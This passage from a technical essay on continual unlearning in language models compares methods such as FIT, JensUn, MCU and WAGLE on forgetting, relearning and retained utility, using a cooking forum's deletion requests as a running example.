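| Catastrophic, irreversible | Gradient ascent, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.1 / 1.8 |
| Limited damage, reversible | RMU, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 48.9 / 58.6 | 79.8 / 64.6 |
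| Limited damage, irreversible | None in the main tests | – | – |

The two gradient ascent models had almost equally low accuracy after unlearning, yet one recovered fully with relearning and the other hardly at all, so accuracy alone could not distinguish them. Membership tests were no more reliable. For the model that hardly recovered, the membership score rose from 26.1 after unlearning to 74.5 after relearning, above its original 70.8, although the model could still predict almost nothing.

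The forum wants the outcome in the last row, but the definition makes it harder to reach than it should be. Xu and colleagues compare the relearned model with the original one, not with a retain model, and in the main tests they used the forget set itself as the relearning data. Any working model would learn those texts if trained on them, including a perfect retain model, which would then count as reversible. After relearning, several models scored higher on the forget set than the original did. NPO with the KL term, for example, reached 83.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have improved the model's representations, but a further round of training on the same texts could also explain the higher scores.

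Relearning on other data is therefore a fairer test. The experiment that took Yi-6B down to zero also varied the source and amount of the relearning data.

| Relearning data, as a share of the forget set's size | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

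The figures are accuracies on the forget set. Unrelated text can't have taught the model the deleted abstracts, so the knowledge behind the 65.7 per cent must have survived in the weights. Some of that knowledge was surely ordinary English and programming syntax, which a retain model would also have. Without a retain model's score, one can't tell how much of the recovery came from memory of the deleted texts.

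Calling the forgetting "irreversible" also requires caution at the highest learning rate, because relearning itself evidently did harm there. After only six requests with gradient ascent and ordinary retain training, the model still scored 77.0 per cent on the forget set, but fine-tuning it on that set lowered the score to 61.6 per cent. With NPO and the KL term, relearning cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 32.2 to 1.6 per cent. Some models that failed to recover might have done so under gentler training.

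Whether lost knowledge can be recovered also depends on the model and the material. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, Yi-6B recovered from 100 unlearning requests under all six methods. When Qwen2.5-7B unlearned mathematics for 100 requests at the same rate, it scored zero on GSM8K after relearning with each of the three methods tried. Developers therefore can't assume that a setting that is safe for one model will be safe for another.

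### The one case that seemed to last

Xu and colleagues found a possible example of lasting, selective removal when they added WAGLE to gradient ascent with ordinary retain training. WAGLE estimates which weights most influence unlearning and updates only those. After 50 requests, accuracy on the forget set was 37.8 per cent, and relearning on half of the retain set raised it to 46.9 per cent. In another run with a higher learning rate, relearning on unrelated text raised forget-set accuracy from 27.8 to 31.5 per cent.

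The first result is weaker than it looks because it used a half-size retain set. Plain gradient ascent also recovered only 45.2 per cent when the retained text was 60 per cent of the forget set's size. The run with unrelated text is better evidence, since plain gradient ascent reached 65.7 per cent with a full-sized set. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different learning rates and numbers of requests.

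In the run with unrelated text, removal also lowered accuracy on the retain set from 65.5 to 51.4 per cent, and relearning raised it only to 53.5 per cent. Xu and colleagues saw similar patterns on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. They call the case "seemingly irreversible" because they did not try to relearn the forget set itself.

### JensUn: a fixed target and a bounded loss

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, give the model something definite to say in place of the removed answer. Their method, JensUn, trains it to reply "No idea" to questions about the forget set, repeating or cutting the phrase to match the length of the original answer. On the retain set, it trains the model to reproduce the original model's predictions. Both parts use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between two probability distributions P and Q:

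JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P, M) + ½ · KL(Q, M), where M = ½(P + Q).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence used in the KL retain term can grow without limit, while JSD never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The forget loss is therefore bounded above and below, so training can run longer without the runaway losses of gradient ascent.

The two divergences also push differently at the start. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the next word of the refusal. The total size of the gradient on the model's output scores is

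2(1 − q) for KL, and q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q) for JSD.

Before unlearning, a model is unlikely to answer "No idea", so the probability q of that answer might be 0.0001. KL then pushes with a strength of almost 2, and JSD with about 0.0009. The retain term's gradient is zero at first because the model still matches the original exactly, so under KL the forget term dominates the early updates and does damage that later training doesn't repair. Under JSD, the push grows slowly, peaks at about 0.31 when q is near a third, and fades as the refusal becomes certain.

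Singh and colleagues tested this on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They asked each question in up to 15 wordings, with and without other questions before it, and counted a fact as remembered if any attempt produced it. On Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, JensUn lowered accuracy on this strict measure from 76 per cent to zero. Accuracy on the retain set fell from 60.1 to 56.0 per cent. Another model rated the unlearned model's general replies almost as good as the original's.

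They then fine-tuned the models again, either on unrelated data or on the retain set.

| Method and unlearning steps | After unlearning | After training on unrelated data | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn, 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| RMU, 200 | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| RMU, 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| KL to the same refusal, 400 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
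| Gradient ascent with retain training, 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |

After 400 unlearning steps, JensUn stayed at 3 per cent in both tests, while RMU, the next-best method, reached 23 per cent after training on the retain set. But at the default 200 steps, the two were nearly equal on that test. The extra steps helped JensUn and hardly changed the other methods, so a longer run isn't enough by itself to make removal last. The gradient formula explains why JensUn preserves utility, but not why its deletions last longer than those of KL, which trains towards the same words.

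Other tests support the result. When Singh and colleagues retrained the model on two of the five deleted topics, accuracy on the other three was 5 per cent after 200 steps and 15 per cent after 1,000. Quantization to eight or four bits did not restore the facts. These results are better evidence of removal than a refusal would be, because a model that had only learned to refuse should start answering again after retraining on related questions.

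JensUn has not been tested on a stream of requests. In the nearest test, it removed knowledge of ten well-known people at once from another small model, and then of 20. With 20 people and the same settings, the model still answered 16.9 per cent of direct questions correctly, up from 6.1 per cent with ten. In a stream, the fading push should help with text that an earlier request has already taught the model to refuse. Refusals could also spread to questions that the model should still answer. After the historical test, 4.2 per cent of 4,000 answers to related retained questions were refusals or broken text. The forum would have to monitor this rate if each departing member's request further trained the model to say "No idea".

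### Why some directions are easier to reverse

Xiao and colleagues looked inside the model for the cause of relearning. For every token, a layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. A few dominant directions account for nearly all the variation, and thousands of minor ones account for the rest.

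They found that ordinary unlearning moves the representations mainly along the dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90 per cent of that movement. It reverses much less of the movement along minor directions. Under some simplifying assumptions, they derive the share that relearning recovers along direction k:

recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a positive constant. Suppose that one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 99 per cent of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5 per cent along the second.

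The dominant directions carry features that many texts share. In the forum's model, one of them might separate recipes from conversation. Nearly every new post produces gradients that help restore such a feature, and these gradients add up. A minor direction might carry some detail of one member's kitchen. Gradients from other people's posts are weak along that direction and conflict with each other, so they largely cancel. Unlearning mostly misses the minor directions for the same reason, since its gradients also add up along features the forgotten texts share.

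The derivation assumes that the relearning data resemble the forget set. It also assumes that the model's representations change in proportion to changes in its weights, which is reasonable only for small updates. It therefore supports few conclusions about a model that has changed a lot over 300 requests.

Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average direction and the most dominant ones from each representation before computing the forget loss:

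h′ = h − Σ (h · vₖ) vₖ,

where the sum runs over the eight or 32 directions to exclude. The loss then pushes mainly along the minor directions. MCU needs a base method that works on representations. One of these is RMU, and another, MLP Breaking, trains the outputs of certain layers to stand at right angles to their original values.

Xiao and colleagues also combined MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients rather than from the loss. They used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity knowledge that could help attackers, where guessing would score 25 per cent. After unlearning all the material, they fine-tuned the model on four fifths of it and tested on the remaining fifth. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

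| Method | MMLU | Forget accuracy | Forget accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| With MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| With sharpness-aware training | 58.0 | 25.6 | 47.4 |
| With CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| With CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| With CIR and sharpness-aware training | 65.3 | 26.2 | 28.5 |

MCU alone achieved little. Most of the improvement came from CIR, which applies the same idea at another point in the calculation, and adding MCU to CIR gained another 5.6 points. The combination still gave the lowest accuracy after relearning on the other two datasets, which cover biology and the dates of historical events. It also helped on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

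Nobody has run MCU over successive requests, and Xiao and colleagues leave quantization to future work. MCU also takes longer. The combination needed 208 steps instead of 96 to reach the same forget accuracy as CIR alone on the cybersecurity questions, and 231 instead of 154 on biology. The forum would have to repeat the component analysis for each new forget set.

### Sharpness-aware training and distillation

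Sharpness-aware training tries to make the forgetting hold for every set of weights near the final one. In place of the loss L(θ), it minimises the worst loss within a small radius ρ:

minimise over θ: the maximum of L(θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

If later fine-tuning moves the weights by less than ρ, the knowledge should stay hidden. Finding nearby weights that would reveal the knowledge requires an extra gradient calculation, which roughly doubles the computation per step.

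Xiao and colleagues judge its benefits to be limited and inconsistent, which is fair for most of their results. On biology, adding it to CIR raised accuracy after relearning from 29.7 to 31.4 per cent, while adding MCU lowered accuracy to 26.4 per cent. But on cybersecurity it gave the best result of any combination they tried, ahead of MCU. The two ideas are also compatible, since a loss that avoids dominant directions could also be flat around its minimum.

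UnDIAL uses distillation, which trains a model to imitate a teacher's predictions. The teacher is the original model with its scores for the unwanted words lowered. In Xu and colleagues' continual unlearning tests on Yi-6B, UnDIAL's deletions did not last. At the lowest learning rate, accuracy on the forget set fell to 46.5 per cent, and relearning raised it back to 79.5. At ten times that rate, accuracy fell to 7.9 per cent and relearning raised it to 61.3, the highest figure among the four extra methods.

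The likely weakness is that the student starts from the teacher's weights and can match the new predictions with a shallow change. A student that started from random weights could learn only what the teacher's predictions revealed. Training one would take much more compute, possibly almost as much as the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

| Method | Successive requests | Quantization | Main extra cost |
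|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | Not tested | Knowledge stayed hidden | Longer training, and the original model as a reference |
| MCU with CIR | Not tested | Not tested | Component analysis and up to twice the steps |
| Sharpness-aware training | Not tested | Not tested | An additional gradient at each step |
| UnDIAL | Tested, fully reversible at low learning rates | Not tested | Predictions from a teacher model |
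| WAGLE with gradient ascent | 50 requests, seemingly lasting | Not tested | Estimating the influence of each weight |

The table covers only the experiments described here, and one can't rank the methods by their accuracies after relearning. RMU came second to JensUn in the historical test, with 23 per cent accuracy after training on retained questions. In the cybersecurity test, its accuracy returned to 54.6 per cent, close to the original 57.6, because the fine-tuning there used closely related deleted material. JensUn might also look weaker after that kind of fine-tuning.

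### Drift against recovery

Xu and colleagues measured how far gradient ascent had moved Yi-6B's internal representations after 100 unlearning requests. At each layer, they measured how far the average representation of the forgotten texts had moved along the original model's two most dominant directions, then averaged the results over the layers. This average is a proxy for parameter drift.

| Learning rate | Movement after unlearning | Movement left after relearning | Forget accuracy after relearning |
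|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.6 | 2.1 | 80.8% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 11.5 | 1.4 | 80.0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 133.2 | 104.6 | 2.1% |

Runs with large movement had lasting losses, while runs with small movement recovered. Xu and colleagues repeated the runs with four random seeds and shuffled requests, and the pattern held. Even at the lowest learning rate, where movement was small, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5 to 14.4 per cent. Gradient ascent thus badly damaged the model at every setting in the table, and the learning rate determined only whether fine-tuning could undo the harm.

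Interactions between changes to different layers matter more when an unlearning update is large. If unlearning changes every layer, the final output contains the effect of each change alone, the effect of each pair together, and so on. A model with 32 layers has 32 single effects and 496 pair effects. If each layer changes by 0.1 per cent and all the effects add up, the single changes contribute 3.2 per cent and the pairs about 0.05 per cent. If each layer changes by ten per cent, the pairs contribute more than the single changes. Recovering the knowledge with a short fine-tuning run then means undoing many interacting changes.

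A stream of unlearning requests can take a model from the mild case to the severe one with no change in settings. At the highest learning rate, the gradient ascent model scored 36 per cent on both the forget and retain sets after six requests, and relearning raised those scores to 70.5 and 58.7 per cent. After 100 requests, relearning could recover almost nothing.

Before that point, the forum could repair its model by fine-tuning it on ordinary text. But the repair might also restore departed members' posts, since even unrelated text raised accuracy on the forget set from zero to 65.7 per cent in the relearning experiment. The forum would therefore have to check every old deletion again after each repair.

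### Does direction matter more than size?

The best evidence that the choice of directions matters is a control experiment by Xiao and colleagues, who used the same base method and removed 32 directions from the loss each time. After relearning, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 31.6 per cent when they removed the dominant directions, 36.9 per cent when they removed directions from further down the ranking, and 37.6 per cent when they removed random ones, which was about the same as removing none.

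This experiment holds the number of excluded directions constant, but not the size of the resulting weight change. MCU needs more steps to reach the same forget accuracy, so it may also move the weights further. An experiment that matched the total distance and varied only the direction would show whether direction alone makes the difference.

Some other results are also hard to explain by the size of the change alone. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ moved the representations by 2.56 on Xu and colleagues' scale, and relearning restored forget accuracy to 77.2 per cent. NPO at 6 × 10⁻⁵ moved them by half as much, yet relearning restored accuracy to only 43.6 per cent. The high learning rate may have hampered relearning again. But the scale measures movement only along the two most dominant directions, which are the easiest to reverse according to Xiao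 and colleagues, and NPO may have made larger changes in other directions.

For a given method, a larger change is harder to reverse, but it also does more damage to the model, so making the change larger is a poor way to make removal last. In the cybersecurity test, CIR and MCU together left the model at 64.7 on MMLU, close to the original 65.1, and still resisted relearning much better than methods that damaged it more. On present evidence, choosing the right directions for the change seems to give a better trade-off between utility and durability than making the change larger.

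It might also suit a stream of deletion requests. The minor directions carry the details specific to a text, which the forum has to remove, while the dominant ones carry shared features, such as recipe language, that the forum wants to keep. If each member's deletion used mostly different minor directions, the changes would partly cancel and drift would build up more slowly.

Changes that make removed knowledge hard to recover also make mistakes hard to repair. If an update along minor directions accidentally erased part of a remaining member's posts, fine-tuning on the rest of the forum would not easily bring them back. One such error would be hard to notice, and the forum would have no easy way to reverse the errors that accumulated over 300 requests.

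## How far does FIT meet all four demands?

FIT keeps the objectives of single-shot unlearning and adds three steps. For each request, it discards text that repeats earlier requests, picks an unlearning method to suit what remains, and updates only about a quarter of the model's layers. Xu and colleagues designed each step to counter one of the three causes of collapse they identify: repeated removal of similar content, unstable updates and parameter drift.

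Suppose a member called Bob leaves the cooking forum. His posts contain his name and street, along with many phrases that members who left before him also used.

### Filtering out repeated text

FIT cuts Bob's posts into chunks of fixed length. A small language model called SimCSE turns each chunk x into a list of numbers e(x), its embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. FIT then looks for the closest match among the chunks it has unlearned before:

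s* = the maximum of cos(e(x), e(m)) over all past chunks m.

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. If s* is below a threshold τ, FIT treats the chunk as new and keeps it for unlearning.

"My name is Bob" may well score above the threshold if an earlier request contained "My name is Alice". FIT therefore gives similar chunks a second test. It computes the model's loss on the whole request, then again with the chunk taken out:

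ΔL = |L_with − L_without|.

If ΔL exceeds a second threshold ε, FIT unlearns the chunk after all. Suppose the model has memorised Bob's profile, with an average loss of 0.2 per token. Without his name, nothing in the text indicates whose street comes next, and the average loss might rise to 1.5. ΔL is then 1.3, so FIT unlearns the chunk. Removing "season to taste and serve" would hardly change the loss, so FIT would drop that chunk.

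The test works less well for details at the end of a text, because nothing after them depends on them. If Bob's street is in the last chunk, ΔL depends only on how much that chunk's loss differs from the average loss of the other chunks. If the model has memorised the whole profile equally well, ΔL will be close to zero, and FIT could discard the street because it resembles another member's address. Xu and colleagues also protect chunks that contain rare words, but this requires word counts from the pretraining data, which are often unavailable.

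As a check on the filter, GPT-4o rated the sensitivity of the discarded text on a five-point scale. The January version of the paper describes the average ratings as close to 1.0, but its table lists averages from 1.50 to 2.00 for the four models. The most common discarded words were neutral, such as "hypothetical" and "pattern". These results suggest that the filter mostly removes harmless text, although the averages don't rule out that it also removed a few addresses.

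Filtering also makes it harder to repeat a failed deletion. If the forum found that an old deletion had worn off and resubmitted the request, every chunk would match the history perfectly. FIT would then ignore the request unless the loss test prevented it, so the forum would need a way to bypass the filter.

The history is also a privacy problem, because it records what the forum promised to erase. FIT compares only the embeddings, so the forum could delete the text. But embeddings that capture the meaning of Bob's posts are still information about Bob, much like the features that O3 stores for its detectors.

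### Choosing a method by importance

FIT next computes an importance score for the remaining text:

IMP(x) = ‖∇_E L(x)‖₂,

where E stands for the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the tokens when they enter the model. The score is the length of the loss gradient with respect to those numbers. FIT sorts requests into three tiers and gives each tier a different kind of method. Low scores get an aggressive one such as random labels, medium scores get NPO, and high scores get the most cautious one, NPO with the KL retain term. Xu and colleagues based this choice on experiments that compared the six single-shot methods at each level of importance.

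The mathematical case for the score starts from a first-order approximation. If a small change δ is made to the embeddings, then

L(E + δ) ≈ L(E) + ∇_E L · δ,

so, to first order, the loss can change by at most IMP(x) · ‖δ‖. This proves that a high score means the loss is sensitive to small changes in the input. But unlearning changes the weights and leaves the input alone, and the retain set doesn't appear in the formula at all. The inequality therefore can't show that a high-scoring request endangers retained knowledge, or that NPO with the KL term would protect it. In the January version, Xu and colleagues present the argument as a motivation and not as a rigorous bound.

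They also describe the score as a substitute for measuring memorisation that takes less computation, and take the three tiers from Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*. That study defines memorisation of an example as the probability that a model gets the example right after training on it, minus that probability for a model trained without it. In tests on image classifiers, most unlearning methods did worse on more strongly memorised examples because there was more to undo.

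The substitution is doubtful for two reasons. First, the gradient of the loss shrinks as the model becomes confident, so a well-memorised address could get a low importance score and the aggressive treatment. Second, Xu and colleagues themselves say in the January version that highly memorised data need stronger objectives, yet FIT uses its gentlest method on the requests that are supposed to be highly memorised. This protects utility but risks forgetting too little.

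The score may still help in a stream for another reason. When earlier deletions have already lowered the probability of Bob's posts, the gradients on those posts grow, which makes the score more likely to assign his request to a cautious method. This would reduce overshoot on half-forgotten text, which ALKN's soft labels are also meant to prevent. One could test both explanations on PCH, because comparing its fine-tuned and retain models gives a direct estimate of memorisation.

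Random labels are also risky when the forget and retain sets are closely entangled in the model's internal representations. Zhao and colleagues found that relabelling methods did very badly in such cases. They suggest that teaching the model a wrong label for one example also pushes retained examples that it represents similarly towards that label. Recipes by different members are very similar in this sense, but the importance score doesn't measure how close Bob's posts are to anyone else's.

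### Choosing which layers to change

Finally, FIT decides where to make the update. It sets the weights of one layer to zero, measures the loss on Bob's posts, restores the layer and moves on to the next. The score of layer ℓ is

s_ℓ = |L_masked(ℓ) − L_original|.

FIT updates the 25 per cent of layers with the highest scores and freezes the rest. It therefore updates eight layers in a 32-layer model, and more in deeper models.

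The procedure approximates the Shapley value, which divides credit among contributors by averaging what each adds to every possible group of the others. With 32 layers there are more than four billion groups, so FIT measures only what each layer adds to all the others. This can miss duplicated knowledge. If two layers each hold enough information for the model to produce Bob's street, removing either one alone changes little, and both get low scores.

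A high score also doesn't prove that a layer stores Bob's data. Some layers are needed to process any text, and zeroing one of those would raise the loss on a bread recipe just as much. In the January version, the same six to nine layers came up consistently in each of four models, as one would expect if the scores partly measured general importance. Subtracting each layer's score on retained text would help separate its general importance from its role in storing Bob's data.

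Unlearning may not need to target the place where the knowledge is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) confined new facts to a randomly chosen tenth of the vectors that are thought to store facts in the model. They then unlearned the facts by updating either those vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere. Both choices gave about the same trade-off between forgetting and utility for all four unlearning methods and both models they tried. In a separate test, three existing ways of locating knowledge, including WAGLE, did worse than choosing vectors at random.

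The location of the changes seems to matter more for recovery. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they knew exactly which weights had learned invented people's personal details. They scored how closely each unlearning method's changes matched those weights, from 0.5 for indiscriminate changes to 1 for a perfect match. SimNPO scored 0.515 when it removed email addresses from a model with one billion weights. A version of gradient ascent with retain training that was given the locations of the right weights scored 0.915. After further fine-tuning on other people's details, this version leaked the fewest email addresses, although SimNPO did equally well on phone and driver's licence numbers.

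FIT has not been tested on these models, and choosing whole layers would be an imprecise way to target the relevant weights in them. Boglioni and colleagues scattered those weights at random across nearly all layers, so any eight layers out of 32 would contain only about a quarter of them. Ordinary training may concentrate knowledge more than that, but ordinary models come with no record of which weights hold it.

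### Scores after 300 requests

Xu and colleagues tested FIT and nine other methods on 300 PCH requests. On Llama-3-8B, FIT finished with a Forget Degree of 0.73 and a Retain Utility of 0.71, compared with 0.64 and 0.63 for O3 and 0.60 and 0.62 for ALKN. On Qwen3-14B, the largest model tested, FIT scored 0.89 and 0.78. The table gives the final Forget Degree and Retain Utility, in that order, for the other three models. PISCES is a model-editing method that removes concepts by masking internal features.

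| Method | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Yi-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (GA) | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| GA+KL | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Random labels | 0.09 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| PISCES | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.52 / 0.46 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.04 / 0.07 |
| GA+GD | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.24 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 0.64 |
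| NPO+KL | 0.89 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| ALKN | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.76 / 0.74 |
| O3 | 0.64 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.89 / 0.80 |
| FIT | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.91 / 0.82 |

The rows of zeros are models that had collapsed, most of them within the first 60 or 120 requests. In *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced NPO, gradient ascent improved forgetting only briefly before the model began to write gibberish. Plain NPO took longer to collapse. On Yi-6B, its Forget Degree fell from 0.57 after 60 requests to 0.43, 0.18, 0.11 and finally 0.04.

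Adding the KL retain term to NPO made a large difference. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the combination outperformed both ALKN and O3, although it was not designed for continual unlearning. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it fell well behind them, so a good result on one model does not reliably predict the result on another.

FIT has the highest final scores on every model in the table, but some of its leads are small. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FIT leads O3 by 0.08 on both measures, which is unlikely to be chance because repeated runs varied by about 0.04 or 0.05. On Yi-6B, the lead is only 0.02 and repeated runs varied by about 0.03 or 0.04, so that lead could be chance.

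O3 and ALKN were also ahead at some earlier checkpoints. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, O3 had a Forget Degree of 0.88 after 180 requests, compared with 0.87 for FIT, and ALKN had the best Retain Utility, at 0.80 against 0.79. Differences this small could come from the estimated baselines PCH uses at intermediate stages. FIT's advantage on this model appeared mainly between 240 and 300 requests, when O3's Forget Degree fell from 0.79 to 0.74 and FIT's rose from 0.80 to 0.82.

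### Did the models keep their other abilities?

The next table shows accuracy, in per cent, on three general tests after 300 requests. CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Xu and colleagues left out O3, FIT's closest rival on PCH, because its detectors weren't compatible with the testing software.

| Model and test | Retain model | FIT | ALKN | NPO+KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
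| Llama-2-7B-chat, MMLU | 47.3 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 42.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, CommonsenseQA | 58.9 | 57.8 | 58.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, GSM8K | 27.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 21.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MMLU | 67.0 | 66.5 | 58.0 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CommonsenseQA | 75.3 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 76.4 | 65.1 | 60.6 | 62.2 |
| Yi-6B, MMLU | 64.0 | 63.5 | 58.5 | 57.4 |
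| Yi-6B, CommonsenseQA | 73.6 | 72.9 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Yi-6B, GSM8K | 38.4 | 37.6 | 32.1 | 31.9 |

After unlearning with FIT, the models' scores fell by about one point or less on the two multiple-choice tests. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 11 points, falling from 76.4 to 65.1, and Qwen3-14B lost about ten. Small errors add up over a long answer. If a typical solution has 100 tokens, one additional fatal error in about every 600 tokens would be enough to cause Llama-3-8B-Instruct's drop. Llama-2-7B-chat and Yi-6B, which are weaker at math, lost less than a point each.

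Retain Utility also fell further than the multiple-choice scores. After 300 requests, it was 0.78 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while MMLU had barely changed. The damage seems to affect mainly material that resembles the deleted items and entered the model in the same way, which for the forum would be the posts of everyone who stayed.

FIT therefore meets the third demand, resistance to catastrophic forgetting, better than any other method in these tests, but not completely. Its scores on Llama-2-7B-chat hardly changed throughout the stream. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they fell from 0.92 to 0.82 and from 0.87 to 0.78 between 60 and 300 requests. A forum that loses three members a week would reach 300 requests in about two years, and each request would be much longer than a typical PCH item.

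The results also don't show how well FIT would withstand an attacker who floods it with requests to damage the model, because the 300 PCH requests were not chosen to do harm. The filter should discard simple repeats, but the attacker could vary the text.

All these figures come from the team that developed FIT. Their project page links to the code, a model and the dataset, so others can repeat the tests. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), published nine months after FIT, used ALKN and O3, but not FIT, as its comparison methods for streams. The largest model in FIT's tests had 14 billion parameters, and the differences between the five models are too irregular to predict how it would perform on a much larger one. For example, the best Retain Utility was on a seven-billion-parameter model and the worst on one with eight billion.

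### Why gradient ascent with a retain term seems to improve

Gradient ascent with ordinary retain training (GA+GD) behaves strangely in these tests. On Llama-3-8B, its scores start near zero and climb as requests accumulate. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they go up, down and up again:

| Requests | 60 | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget Degree | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
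| Retain Utility | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The model's apparent improvement at forgetting over time probably occurs because gradient ascent ruins the model early on and the retain training then partly repairs it. Suppose the retain model scores 0.40 on the forget set. A ruined model that scores 0.01 has a Forget Degree of about 0.02. If retain training raises its score to 0.17, its Forget Degree rises to about 0.43. This counts as progress because the score is still below the retain model's 0.40, even though the model has become better at answering questions about deleted items.

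Retain training can raise scores on deleted text without using any of it. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) works out the effect of a single step of ordinary training on retained data with learning rate η. To first order, the loss on the forget set changes by

−η · (∇L_forget · ∇L_retain).

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and training that lowers the loss on the retain set also lowers it on the forget set. In a collapsed model the gradients should be very similar, because both sets use the same grammar and question-and-answer format. Training on the retained items therefore teaches the model to write answers again, including answers about deleted items.

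The length of the stream adds to this effect. GA+GD lowers an item's probability during the request to delete it, but retain training continues in every later request. By the end, an item deleted in the tenth request has gone through 290 more rounds of retain training.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found something similar when it varied the learning rate in single runs on arithmetic. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was about 87 per cent on both the retained and the unwanted problems. After GA+GD at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, accuracy was 18 per cent on the retained problems and zero on the unwanted ones. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it was 80 per cent on the retained problems and 28 per cent on the unwanted ones.

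The repair is unreliable and incomplete. On Qwen3-14B, GA+GD's scores fell over the stream instead of rising. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the final model scored 68.7 per cent on CommonsenseQA but only 24.6 per cent on MMLU (about the same as guessing) and 1.1 per cent on GSM8K. A forum that tracked only Forget Degree might think such a model was steadily improving.

### What each part of FIT contributes

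Xu and colleagues also tested FIT with one part removed at a time. Removing the adaptive choice of method did the most harm, with the earliest and sharpest drops in both PCH scores and the lowest accuracy on the three general tests. Removing the filter did harm more gradually, with larger losses on the harder tests. Updating all the layers caused moderate but steady losses.

The strength of the first result depends on which fixed method replaces the adaptive choice. A stream of 300 random-label updates would ruin almost any model, whereas NPO+KL alone did quite well on Llama-2-7B-chat. The most informative comparison would keep the filter and the layer selection but use NPO+KL for every request. If that version came close to full FIT, most of the benefit would come from being cautious, and the importance score would add little.

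A similar check is missing for the layers. The ablation compares the eight highest-scoring layers with all 32, so it changes both which layers FIT updates and how many. Lee, Hwang and colleagues' results suggest that eight random layers might work just as well, in which case FIT could skip the masking test.

### Is it simple and cheap?

FIT uses single-shot objectives unchanged, and in that sense keeps their simplicity. It needs only a model whose weights the owner can train, and it handled three kinds of text on five models. A developer could presumably replace NPO with a newer method of the same type.

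FIT's procedure is less simple than its objectives. Someone has to choose the chunk length, the thresholds τ and ε, the boundaries between the three tiers, the share of layers to update and the usual settings for each unlearning method. The tier boundaries need particular care because gradient size differs between models and may depend on text length. Unlike O3, FIT also needs retained data, which its cautious method uses.

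Memory is one of its strengths. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Xu and colleagues measured the following use of graphics memory:

| Method | Gigabytes |
|---|---|
| O3 | 22.1 |
| PISCES | 27.5 |
| FIT | 41.8 |
| Random labels | 79.2 |
| GA, NPO | 81.7 |
| NPO+KL | 86.7 |
| GA+GD | 88.4 |
| GA+KL | 89.1 |
| ALKN | 140.9 |

FIT needs about half as much memory as gradient ascent because the optimiser keeps its running averages only for the layers being updated. It uses less than a third of ALKN's memory but almost twice as much as O3. However, FIT's finished model runs like any other, while O3's detectors add computation to every question.

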